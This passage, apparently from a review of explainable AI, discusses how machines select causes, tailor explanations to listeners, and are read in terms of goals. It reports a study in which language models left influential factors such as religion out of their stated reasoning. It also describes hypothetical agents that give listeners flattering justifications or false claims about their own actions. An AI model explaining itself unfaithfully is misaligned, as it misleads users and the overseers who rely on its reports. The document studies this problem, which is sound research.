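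Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct and incorrect statements about how the program worked.

| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding | Trust and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Most trusted |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | Poor return on effort |
| High | Low | Among the worst | More trust than with low soundness, but high effort |
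| Low | High | Second-best average | Least trusted, best return on effort |

The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, though having both worked best. They had expected the medium version to be the best compromise. Only two participants mentioned the program's percentage of certainty, once each, which fits Miller's claim about probabilities.

This study had only four or five people in each group, so it can suggest an effect but not establish one. A researcher also asked participants after every song why the program had recommended it, which gave them a reason to study the explanations. Most users of a music service have no such reason. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a larger 2018 study by Narayanan and colleagues that suggests the opposite. Its 100 participants took longer and were less satisfied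 when explanations were larger or repeated variables.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compares complete and selective explanations directly, using answers from 698 people to a 2022 survey. Each person read about one automated decision, such as a medical diagnosis, and ranked six explanations of it. Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest for sufficiency, understanding, usefulness and trust. But when the decision was a rejected loan, they preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with a successful applicant. A person who wants to know what to change may well prefer a short answer, while someone judging whether a decision makes sense wants more detail. The survey measured preferences about invented cases and did not test which explanation would help people decide better.

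### What a natural selection can leave out

The main danger in copying how people select causes is that a machine could give short, agreeable explanations that omit a cause of harm. This argument holds only if people treat constant conditions as background, those conditions can matter for safety or fairness, and readers don't notice when they are missing.

The experiments above support the claim about constant conditions, but what counts as normal depends on who is asking. A user may take the agent's wide permissions for granted, while someone checking the server's security would find them alarming. If explanations cite only what is abnormal, the permissions can therefore be left out of an explanation for the user but included in one for the security reviewer.

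Those permissions also show how a constant condition can matter for safety. They let the agent move other people's backups this time, and would let it do more damage another time. The equivalent for fairness is a factor that slightly shifts every decision a system makes, and so never stands out in any of them.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that changed language models' decisions but were rarely cited in their reasoning. They tested seven models on job applications, loans and university admissions. They had another model produce pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as a name or a sentence about religion, and compared the decisions. They then checked whether the written reasoning cited that difference as a reason. They counted a factor as unmentioned if it significantly changed the outcomes but was cited as a reason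 in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the debts as an insurmountable problem in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other. All seven models were influenced by at least one factor they did not mention. Most effects were between about 2 and 6 percentage points, and those for gender and ethnicity favoured women and minorities.

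Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or not, and warn that the paired applications may have differed in unintended ways. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The study shows that machines can leave out influential factors, but it doesn't show that they do so because they imitate how people select causes.

Some evidence suggests that readers miss such gaps. Kulesza and colleagues asked participants separately how accurate and how complete their explanations were, and the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Even participants given true but incomplete explanations rated them only slightly higher for accuracy than for completeness. Ahn and Alikhani also found that some participants liked an explanation because it named a factor they already believed in ("income matters", one wrote about the loan).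 An explanation that cites income and leaves out religion would satisfy such a reader. A reader could not detect the omission from a single loan decision either, and finding it took a comparison of up to 2,500 applications.

The argument is therefore strong for people who have to oversee a system. It is weaker for someone who only needs to know what to do next, such as the user who wants to recover the backups and can manage without a list of permissions.

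### Guiding the selection and opening it up

One reply is that a machine need not copy people's habits blindly. *Selective Explanations* (2023) proposes asking users, or a panel of similar people, which reasons they consider important in a few examples, then using their answers to select reasons in new cases. Depending on the task, the system can select reasons for their relevance, abnormality or changeability. Ahn and Alikhani report that this kind of input reduced people's over-reliance on the system.

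However, selecting causes for relevance can conflict with selecting them for abnormality. Selecting for relevance favours reasons that match the user's own thinking, so it may remove a cause the user would never have suspected. Selecting for abnormality can put useful but unexpected reasons first. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) applies selection theories to text from language models. GPT-4o and human experts checked explanations with questions such as whether the text selected the causes most relevant to the user. Such a check can show that an explanation follows the theory, but not that it helps a student.

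A short explanation can also let the user look further. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment where people could open the documents an AI system had used. They overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful source of information, whether or not the system was right and whether or not they also saw an explanation. But people who said they relied more on the system tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less were more likely to use the documents. So the people who most need to check the system may be the least likely to do it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a similar problem in an online decision task, where participants often spent very little time on the explanations they were given.

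Further questions also help only if a person thinks to ask them. The server's user might ask about the running job, but probably not about permissions that nobody has mentioned. An agent could state the permissions it used, whatever the question. A loan applicant can't ask about an influence that shows up only across thousands of decisions, so an auditor would have to compare many pairs of applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

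## Explanation as conversation

Which causes are worth citing also depends on who is asking. The user of the shared server may not know about the running job, but the colleague who started it does, so telling her about it would explain nothing. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) distinguishes finding the cause of an event, which a person can do alone, from explaining the event to someone else. Explaining it means answering another person's question, so an explanation has to follow the rules of conversation.

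In Hilton's model, the explainer first looks for the account most likely to be true. For the Challenger disaster, this account might begin as vaguely as "something about the booster rocket" and become more precise as investigators learn more. The explainer then fits the account to the question being asked, a step Hilton calls tuning. Someone who asks about the shuttle's design should hear about the faulty seals, while someone who asks about the decision to launch that day should hear about the cold weather, which stiffened the rubber in the seals. Both answers come from the same account and are equally likely to be true.

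Hilton also tested whether people distinguish between a cause they find irrelevant and one they no longer believe in (discounting). In one example, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. The blow seems to explain this until one learns that it was part of a routine factory test, after which a fault in the glass seems a better explanation. Participants who learned about the test did not significantly change their belief that the blow broke the watch, but they rated the blow as a worse, less informative and less relevant explanation. In another example, a worker blames his factory for his lung cancer. Participants who learned that he smoked heavily and that the disease ran in his family came to doubt that the factory was to blame.

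The difference affects what people should do next. If investigators rule out the fuel tank as a cause of the explosion, they have no reason to redesign it. But the seals still need a redesign, even if the cold better answers a question about the launch date.

### Grice's four maxims

The rules come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in a cooperative conversation follow four maxims. A machine's explanation can break any of them:

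| Maxim | What it requires | How the server agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | It claims to have asked the owner of the backups, but its log shows no such message |
| Quantity | Give as much information as the listener needs, and no more | It prints every command it ran that afternoon |
| Relation | Be relevant | It describes how it copied the backups when the user asked why |
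| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | It mentions "an open file handle" to someone who has never heard the term |

The maxims can conflict. Hilton points out that a vague explanation is likely to be true but not very useful, and that each added detail makes it more useful but also more likely to be wrong. For example, "Several factors influenced this decision" is almost certainly true, but a loan applicant learns nothing useful from it.

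People adjust their explanations to what a listener knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a fight at school, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. The researchers told participants that this person already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants tended to cite causes they thought the listener did not know about.

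Listeners, in turn, assume that speakers follow the maxims. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. People who also read irrelevant details about the student made less extreme predictions. In a later study, the effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the details at random. Presumably, people had assumed the details were relevant because someone had chosen to mention them. A program that lists 20 feature weights, most of them close to zero, may therefore lead users to give less weight to the few that matter.

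Some designers now build on the maxims directly. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules nurses' shifts under 20 policies, each with a penalty for breaking it. For example, the penalty is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses for leaving a shift short, and 3 points for splitting a nurse's weekly days off. To explain a decision, the program works out what would have happened had it decided differently and reports the undesirable result. This contrast helps to keep the answer short and relevant, but the program can't use it to determine what the person asking already knows.

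### Common ground

Common ground is what two parties know, and know that they both know. The server agent and the colleague may both know about the running job, but the job is not part of their common ground until each has some sign that the other knows.

In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used the term grounding for adding to common ground. In their account, a contribution to a conversation is complete only when the listener has shown that they understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. The listener can show this with a nod, a sensible next question or the right action. "OK" may be enough after the agent reports that it has moved the backups, but not after it explains how to restore them.

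By this standard, most machine explanation formats provide only half of a contribution. A loan program that prints its reasons cannot detect when the applicant has misread them. MYCIN did not take earlier questions into account, so it could not build on what the physician had just learned. The problem is worse in joint work, where each action can change what the parties need to know about each other.

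### Choosing what to say

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, turn the choice of an explanation into a calculation. They assume that a listener has a model m of the world, and usually asks "why?" after an event that was improbable according to m. The question therefore suggests that m is incomplete or wrong. If the listener watched earlier events without asking about them, m probably accounts for those. The explainer combines these clues by Bayes' rule to estimate m, then compares the possible statements. The value of a statement u is:

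V(u) = E_m [ Σ γ^(t′ − t) × p(e_t′ | r(m, u)) ], summed over all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the time of the question, e_t′ is the event at time t′, and r(m, u) is the listener's model after hearing u. The sum measures how probable the present event and later ones will seem to the listener. The number γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later events less weight. E_m is the average over the models the listener might have. The explainer subtracts a penalty for the statement's length and another for anything the listener already knew, since people can find it condescending to hear the obvious. The explainer is more likely to choose a statement with a higher result.

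Suppose a user and a colleague each ask the server agent why it moved the backups. The user knows only that the agent prefers reversible steps, and the colleague knows only that a job was using the temporary files. Each would give the move a probability of 0.2, while someone who knew both facts would give it 0.9. Let γ be 0, so that only the present event counts, and let each stated fact carry a penalty of 0.1, plus 0.2 if the listener already knew it.

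| What the agent states | Score for the user | Score for the colleague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running job | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.35 |
| Its preference for reversible steps | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best answer for the user is the worst one for the colleague, so if the agent can't tell which of them is asking, it should state both facts, even though one will be redundant.

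The agent may still be able to work out who is asking. Suppose the person saw it move other files last week instead of deleting them, and did not ask why. If someone unaware of the preference would have asked 80 per cent of the time, and someone aware of it would not have asked, the person is now five times as likely to be the user as the colleague. Mentioning only the job then scores (5 × 0.8 − 0.1) / 6 = 0.65, which is better than stating both facts.

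To test their model, Chandra and colleagues asked 100 people to choose explanations in a story about a walk through a small town. Alice is taking Bob to a shop, but she may need cash first, or a street, a shop or the bank may be closed. Bob asks why they are going a certain way, and participants ticked the facts they thought Alice should mention. The model accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in how often people chose each fact. This fell to 51 per cent without the model's penalty for telling Bob what he already knew, but only to 86 per cent when the model always assumed that Bob knew of nothing unusual. The experiment is good evidence that people avoid redundant statements, but weak evidence that they work out in detail what a particular listener believes. It did not measure whether the chosen explanations helped anyone.

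An explanation can also improve what a listener does. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) measures how good an explanation is by how much it raises the listener's expected utility, or how well they can expect their decisions to turn out. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) varied a listener's goals and possible actions across twelve conditions and found that people preferred explanations that communicated the best intervention. Beliefs still matter, because the listener may face other decisions later. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), a simulated speaker that considered both beliefs and actions preferred information that would be useful in many future situations.

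Chandra and colleagues assume that the listener is surprised because their model is wrong. This assumption fits the story in the paper, since Alice always takes the best route. But a machine's action may be surprising because it was a mistake, and an explanation that makes a mistake seem normal does harm.

### A protocol for questions and objections

Even a well-chosen statement can fail, so an explainer also needs rules for what may follow it. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) derived such rules from 398 explanation dialogues, drawn from journalists' interviews, chatbot transcripts, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, and Supreme Court transcripts. They labelled each passage by hand, for example as a why-question, an explanation or a counter-argument, then grouped the labels and worked out which moves followed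 which.

In the resulting protocol, a dialogue usually opens with a question, though the explainer can also begin without being asked. The explainer either answers or first asks for clarification. After an explanation, the explainee can affirm it, which may end the dialogue, or ask a follow-up question, which leads to further explanation. The dialogue can continue as long as the questions concern the original topic, and a new topic starts a new dialogue.

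If the explainee disputes a claim, an argument begins within the explanation. The explainer can accept the objection, counter it or explain further. For example, the server's user might object that the job had finished an hour before the agent moved the backups. The agent then has to concede the point or show that the job was still running. A program that treats the objection as another question may repeat what the user has rejected.

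Madumal and colleagues found arguments in most of the kinds of human conversation they studied, but hardly any in conversations with chatbots. To see whether people would follow the protocol with a machine, they had 14 people play a computer version of Ticket to Ride, a board game about building railway routes. A program tracked the opponent's gaze and predicted their plans, and a hidden person, acting as the assistant, put the predictions into words. In one exchange, the player objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso, and the assistant agreed because the opponent was now looking there.

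Of 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol, and the other five had moves that overlapped in ways it did not allow. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the hidden person was following the protocol and only the player could depart from it. Under the protocol, the explainee's affirmation also counts as proof of understanding. An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton had a separate stage for examining whether the explainee had understood, but Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their recordings. People evidently manage without one when they explain things to each other, but someone who tells a machine "I see" may not have understood and may only want to continue the game.

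### When dialogue became cheap

Language models can now do the hidden person's job. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps people decide when to follow a machine's advice. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw a system's prediction and could change their answer.

One group received no explanation of the predictions. Another could browse five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including feature weights and counterfactuals. Two groups accessed the same explanations through a scripted chat with fixed options, and one version of this chat also discussed the features participants had used in their own decisions. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which selected explanations and rephrased them.

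| Help | Kept their right answer when the system was wrong | Switched to the system's right answer when they were wrong | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about their own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

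With every kind of explanation, people were significantly more likely to give up a correct answer, and the GPT-4 group did so significantly more often than the dashboard group. Only the ordinary scripted chat made people significantly more likely to switch to correct advice. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and all did worse than the system alone, which was right 70 per cent of the time.

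The paper's abstract claims that conversation improved understanding, but the results do not support this. Participants who used the scripted chats did not report significantly better understanding than those with the dashboard. Another measure compared the features participants considered important with those that mattered most to the system. The GPT-4 group scored significantly worse on it than the other groups that received explanations. The measure is crude because a person can understand a system and still disagree with it. Even so, the result suggests that these participants adopted the system's answers but not its reasons.

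The table's first column needs some caution because each person had only about three system errors to resist. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan. Newer models may explain better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but fluency may be part of the problem. The researchers suspect that the assistant made the explanations seem more plausible and led people to overestimate the system.

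### Explaining and persuading

An explanation of advice can also be an argument for that advice. Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar, who extended Hilton's model to arguments, discuss the sentence "The water is hot because the central heating is on." If the listener knows that the water is hot, the sentence explains why. If the listener doubts it, the same sentence is an argument that the water is hot. The participants judging loans were like the listener who doubts. They knew that the system had rejected an applicant, but not whether it was right, and a sentence about the applicant's low income could both explain the rejection and argue for it.

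Tailoring an explanation to its listener makes it harder to tell a faithful account from a justification. Suppose the server's user cares about speed and a security reviewer cares about caution. The agent tells the user that moving the backups was the quickest option, and tells the reviewer that it was the safest. Each has heard the relevant part of a faithful account if the agent weighed both speed and safety, but if speed played no part, the agent has only given the user a justification they wanted to hear.

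Chandra and colleagues' formula does not exclude this. They separately restrict the explainer to true statements. Without that restriction, an invented company rule against deleting temporary files could score as well with the user as the truth about the job. Even with the restriction, the explainer could cite a fact that had no influence on the decision, as long as that fact made the action seem less surprising.

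Judging an explanation by how much it helps the listener doesn't fully solve the problem either. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* accepts that, for a listener with "weird" beliefs or interests, the best explanation may lack some of the usual virtues. If the user wrongly thinks that moving the backups destroyed them, it may help most to say that they still exist, but that doesn't explain why the agent moved them.

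Hilton's model suggests a clearer boundary between explaining and persuading. An explainer works out the causes first and then fits them to the listener, whereas a persuader starts with what they want the listener to accept and looks for reasons that will achieve it. One answer may not show which the agent is doing, but several can. If it is explaining, the user and the security reviewer should be able to fit the answers they received into one account, and the agent should not have to change that account when either asks a follow-up question.

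Persuasion succeeds when the listener agrees, but a good explanation of a wrong prediction should help the listener reject it. By this standard, the explanations that He and colleagues tested mostly persuaded. People became somewhat more willing to accept the system's advice when it was right, and much more willing when it was wrong.

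## Goals, beliefs and values as explanations of action

People explain one another's deliberate actions by citing what the person wanted, believed or valued. These statements are called reason explanations. Telling the user that moving the backups was the quickest option, or the security reviewer that it was the safest, likewise implies that the server agent values speed or safety. A machine can easily produce such explanations, but it is less clear what would make one true of a machine.

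### Causes, reasons and what lies behind them

Malle (2005) argues in *Folk Theory of Mind* that people first judge whether a behaviour was intentional, and that this judgement determines how they explain it. He describes an everyday concept in which people act intentionally if they want an outcome, believe the action will lead to it, intend to perform the action, have the skill for it, and are aware of what they are doing. Across 20 behaviours, ratings of intentionality almost perfectly predicted whether people explained a behaviour with causes or with reasons (the correlation was at least .90).

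People explain unintentional behaviour by its causes. They explain intentional action by the agent's reasons, by the causal history of those reasons, or by the enabling factors that made success possible.

| What the explanation cites | A person | The server agent |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | She was nervous because she really wanted to win the game | It stopped halfway through copying because the network failed |
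| Reasons | She chose psychology because she wants to study counselling and thinks psychology is the right background | It moved the backups because it wanted to free space and believed a job was using the temporary files |
| Causal history | Anne invited Ben to dinner because she is friendly | It moved the backups because its training made it cautious |
| An enabling factor | She hit her free throws because she had practised all week | It managed to move the backups because its account could move any user's files |

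A desire can also cause a reaction without being the person's reason for it. A player may be nervous because she wants to win, but she didn't decide to be nervous in order to win.

Unlike other causes, reasons are subjective and have to make the action reasonable. A reason is what the agent had in mind, whether or not it was true, so "She thought she was late for her class" explains why a student rushed off even if she had plenty of time. But thinking she was late wouldn't explain the rush if she didn't care about being on time. Since listeners expect reasons to fit together, a speaker can give one and let the listener supply the rest. When the server agent mentions the running job, the user can work out that it wanted to free space without interrupting the job.

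A causal history explanation cites something that helped bring about an action but was not part of the agent's reasoning, and the agent need not have been aware of it. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. She may have thought that he broke the window and that she should therefore punish him. Someone else might say she did it because she is a tyrant, but that was not part of her reasoning, and she was probably unaware of the trait at the time. The difference is harder to see with a machine. "The agent prefers reversible steps" gives a reason if the agent compared its options by how easily someone could undo them, but it gives causal history if training only made the agent less likely to delete things.

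Reasons make up about 80 per cent of people's explanations of intentional actions. People cite causal history more often for others' actions than for their own, presumably because they seldom know other people's specific reasons. Someone who says that the agent moved the backups because "it's a cautious model" may likewise be citing a trait because they don't know the agent's specific reason.

The wording of the question also affects the explanation. When Malle and his colleagues asked about difficult actions, participants cited enabling factors 95 per cent of the time when asked "How was this possible?" but only 10 per cent of the time when asked "For what reason?" The agent's wide permissions are an enabling factor, so asking how it was able to move another person's files is more likely to bring up those permissions than asking why it did.

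*How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) divides explanations differently from Malle, into seven categories that include goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions. This model also separates what a person was trying to achieve from what the person is like.

### Do people explain machines in this way?

Miller relies on the argument that people will expect machines to explain themselves in human terms, which assumes that people already think about machines in those terms. There is some evidence that they do. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), de Graaf and Malle reported that people's explanations of robots reveal that they infer mental states. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite this study among the evidence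 that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans.

People can also credit a machine with beliefs it does not have. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video of a person trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen per cent of them explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. Robots arguably have beliefs about things like cups and balls, but not about what people are thinking. Participants who gave this explanation were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation.

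Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied explanations of driving in two steps. First, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car turns right and stops for pedestrians. The researchers told them the car's destination and asked them to write four things about each animation:

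- a description of what the car did;
- an explanation of why it took these actions over different ones to reach its goal;
- an explanation of how it was influenced to take them;
- changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

Half of the writers read that the vehicle was a "self-driving car", while the other half read only "car". In the second step, 382 other people rated 986 of the texts, excluding the plain descriptions. Each person rated 13 texts about one animation. The researchers averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into a single quality score.

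How far raters thought a text addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions was the best predictor of its quality and trust ratings, better than the number of causes it mentioned or its references to other vehicles or the road. Writers also mentioned purposes without being asked to. Phrases such as "in order to" or "to let" appeared in 38 per cent of the plain descriptions, although this count included "have to", which need not express a purpose.

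Explanations of why the car acted and of how it was influenced scored about equally, and both scored slightly but significantly higher than the imagined changes. This is weak evidence against counterfactual explanations, because the researchers asked the writers to change the scene, but the raters judged how well the answers explained what the car had actually done. In an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, people were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with statements of cause. The system in that experiment only determined whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may respond differently to a system complex enough to seem like an agent.

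They also point out that a counterfactual can express a purpose if it changes the action instead of the cause. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" cites a cause, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" implies a reason. The undesirable results that the nurse-scheduling program reports also imply reasons.

Gyevnar and colleagues found that people's explanations of a car's behaviour were about equally good, and referred to goals to the same extent, whether or not the writers had read that the car was self-driving. They conclude that there is no penalty for explaining a machine by its goals. But their study supports only part of this conclusion, that people write about a self-driving car's goals as readily as those of an ordinary car. All the raters answered questions about a "self-driving car", so the study could not show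 whether people find such explanations less satisfying for a machine than for a human driver.

Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that a company could use talk of goals to shift blame. After a crash, a statement about what the car "wanted" may direct attention away from the people who designed it.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of explaining machines by their goals. He called this taking the intentional stance, which means treating a system as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. For example, someone who treats the server agent as wanting to free up space and avoid irreversible steps can predict, without reading its code, that it will compress old logs before it deletes any. In this view, attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behaviour well.

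Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, explains that people's predictions of a robot's behaviour do not depend on whether they think its mental states are real. Two people who attribute the same beliefs and desires to a robot will expect the same behaviour, other things being equal, even if one thinks those states are real and the other thinks they are a convenient fiction.

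Knowing someone's goal can also help predict what they will do when circumstances change. Gyevnar and colleagues note that a person who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual one is closed. Likewise, if the cheaper storage had been full, the agent might have compressed the backups. A user could expect this from knowing the agent's goal, but not from just a list of the commands it ran.

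Dennett's standard doesn't justify every attribution people make. If Pepper has no beliefs about deception, anyone who expects it to be wary of the same person next time will be wrong.

### The case for something inside the machine

The opposing argument is that a reason explanation states what produced an action, so something in the system must play the role of the belief or goal. Accurate predictions alone would then not make the explanation true. Malle's account of everyday explanation supports this reading, since people understand reasons as states the agent combined in its reasoning before acting.

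Suppose two agents move the backups on the same afternoon. One has checked which jobs are running, while the other has learned to move any folder with "backup" in its name and never checks. The explanation "It believed that a job was using the temporary files" fits both agents' actions but is true of only the first. If some job is always running, their behaviour may never reveal the difference.

A defender of Dennett can fairly reply that the difference will show on the first afternoon without a running job, when the first agent will delete the temporary files and the second will move the backups again. But someone who oversees the agent needs to know about the difference before then. The user who asked why the second agent moved the backups has also already received a false answer.

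Programs that plan with explicit goals can meet the stricter condition. Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent chooses its actions using the same goals, beliefs and preferences that its explanations cite. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) describes a robot architecture that produces explanations that track the robot's actual decisions, which follow from principles the robot can describe.

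A learned network may not meet the condition. Nobody programmed a belief about running jobs into it, and training may or may not have produced an internal state that functions as one. If the network is a language model, it can write "I believed a job was running" whether or not it has such a state.

The goal that explains a machine's decision can also belong to someone other than the machine. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a rejected loan applicant might reasonably expect an explanation in terms of the bank's financial goals. That explanation could be true even if nothing in the bank's model functions as a goal.

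### What common explanation methods leave out

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, set aside whether machines really have mental states. They adapt Malle's concepts to ask which parts of a story people need in order to understand a machine's behaviour. In their example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. It is driving at 50 when a bump it could not detect throws it off the road and into a wall. The full story has four parts:

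- The internal representation is how the machine took the world to be. The car took the speed limit to be 50 km/h.
- Representation causes are what led to this. They include the sign, the camera and the debris.
- External causes affected the outcome without affecting the representation, as the bump did.
- The contrast case is a similar situation that turned out differently. A week earlier, the car had a clean camera, drove at 20 km/h and did not crash.

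Jacovi and colleagues argue that people fill in missing parts by guessing, and that a wrong guess leads them to expect behaviour the machine will not show. Each of the common methods they examined leaves out at least one part:

| Explanation method | What it supplies | What the reader may have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | A contrast case | Which similarities mattered, and how the model represented them |
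| Feature weights and highlighted regions | The parts of the input that influenced the model | What the model took those parts to mean and, for text, what the contrast was |
| Concepts detected inside the model | The internal representation | What in the input caused it, and what the contrast was |
| Reasons written by a model | The internal representation, if the text is faithful | The same as for detected concepts |

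For example, a program classifies a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation given is that it detected whiskers. A reader will naturally assume it detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken blades of grass for them. If so, it could also "detect" whiskers in a picture of a rabbit hidden behind tall grass.

Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if further observations don't contradict what a person understood from it. Faithfulness can help, but they don't consider it necessary, so their view is closer to Dennett's than to his critics'. They found the gaps by working through examples with an imagined reader, so their analysis shows where people could go wrong but not how often they do.

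### What would count as evidence

Someone who accepts Dennett's view would look for evidence in how well people predict an agent's behaviour. Researchers could tell one group the agent's goals and beliefs, give another group a list of causes, and ask both what the agent will do in new situations. Gyevnar and colleagues collected only ratings, so they don't show whether explanations by goals would help people predict the car's behaviour.

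Someone who holds the opposing view would want evidence from inside the system. One method, called probing, tests whether a concept can be read from a network's internal activity. Jacovi and colleagues note the common criticism that a network may represent a concept without using it to make decisions. Other methods therefore remove the concept and check whether the decision changes. If the server agent deleted the temporary files after researchers removed only its representation of the running job, that would be good evidence that something in the agent had played the role of the belief.

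A simpler test could partly satisfy both sides. Because reasons are subjective, an agent that acts on its beliefs should act on false ones too. Researchers could run the server task twice when no job is using the temporary files, giving the agent an accurate list of jobs the first time and adding an invented job that uses those files the second time. If the agent deletes the temporary files in the first run and moves the backups in the second, its choice depends on what it believed. If it moves the backups both times, the explanation about the running job is doubtful, even if that explanation predicted the agent's earlier behaviour well.

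The agent's preference for reversible steps would be harder to test this way, because the researchers would need many different tasks, including some in which the reversible step is slower or more expensive.

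## Legible behaviour: inferring purpose from action

Behaviour is legible when an observer can quickly infer the actor's goal from it. Someone who watches an action as it happens can often work out its goal without asking. The user of the shared server saw only the result of the agent's work, so they had to ask for its reasons.

### What surprised the infants

Infants can do this before they can talk. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) described an experiment with moving shapes on a screen. One-year-olds repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Then the researchers removed the rectangle. In one version, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle, which the infants had never seen it do.

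Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. These infants looked longer at the jump, although it was the more familiar movement. For a control group, the rectangle had stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump had never served a purpose. This group looked equally long at both versions. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports that nine-month-olds were also surprised by the needless jump.

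The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra explain this by a principle of rational action. According to this principle, an observer treats a movement as an action with a goal only if it is the most efficient way to reach that goal that the situation allows. The principle connects an action, a goal and a set of constraints, so an observer who knows two of these can infer the third. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely describes a test of each inference:

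| What one-year-olds had to infer | What they saw first | What they looked at longer |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The circle jumping over the rectangle | The same jump with no rectangle |
| The goal | A big ball following a small one off the screen, with a detour around a gap too narrow for it | The big ball passing the small one after the small one had stopped |
| The constraint | The circle jumping over something hidden by a screen | The screen lifting to show that nothing was there |

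To test whether infants simply expect everything to take the shortest path, Csibra, Gergely and others showed them a rectangle that reached a circle through the only gap in a wall, sometimes squeezing through with visible effort. The infants then saw a wall with two gaps, a narrow one on the direct path and a wide one further away. They looked longer when the rectangle squeezed through the narrow gap, so they had apparently expected it to take the longer but easier route.

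A control group showed the opposite pattern. Those infants had first watched the rectangle squeeze through the wall when it could have gone around. Gergely suggests that they either thought the rectangle had a habit of squeezing through or assumed it had a good reason that they couldn't see.

Looking times show what surprised the infants, but not what they were thinking. Csibra argues that infants can assign a goal to an action without assigning beliefs or desires to the actor. He and Gergely call this the teleological stance, which, unlike Dennett's intentional stance, leaves out mental states. David and Ann Premack criticised the original experiment and proposed that infants judge whether a change in the action is appropriate. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (1997) replied that this proposal was a less precise version of their own account.

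### From actions to probable goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning goes from the actions back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the goal seemed before the actor did anything. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so an observer calculates the right-hand side for each possible goal and then scales the results to make them add up to 1.

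Suppose a user watches the server agent and thinks it equally likely that the agent wants to free space without disrupting anyone's work or to free space as fast as possible. The table shows two possible first steps:

| What the agent does | Probability if it wants to avoid disruption | Probability if it wants to be fast | Probability that it wants to avoid disruption, given this step |
|---|---|---|---|
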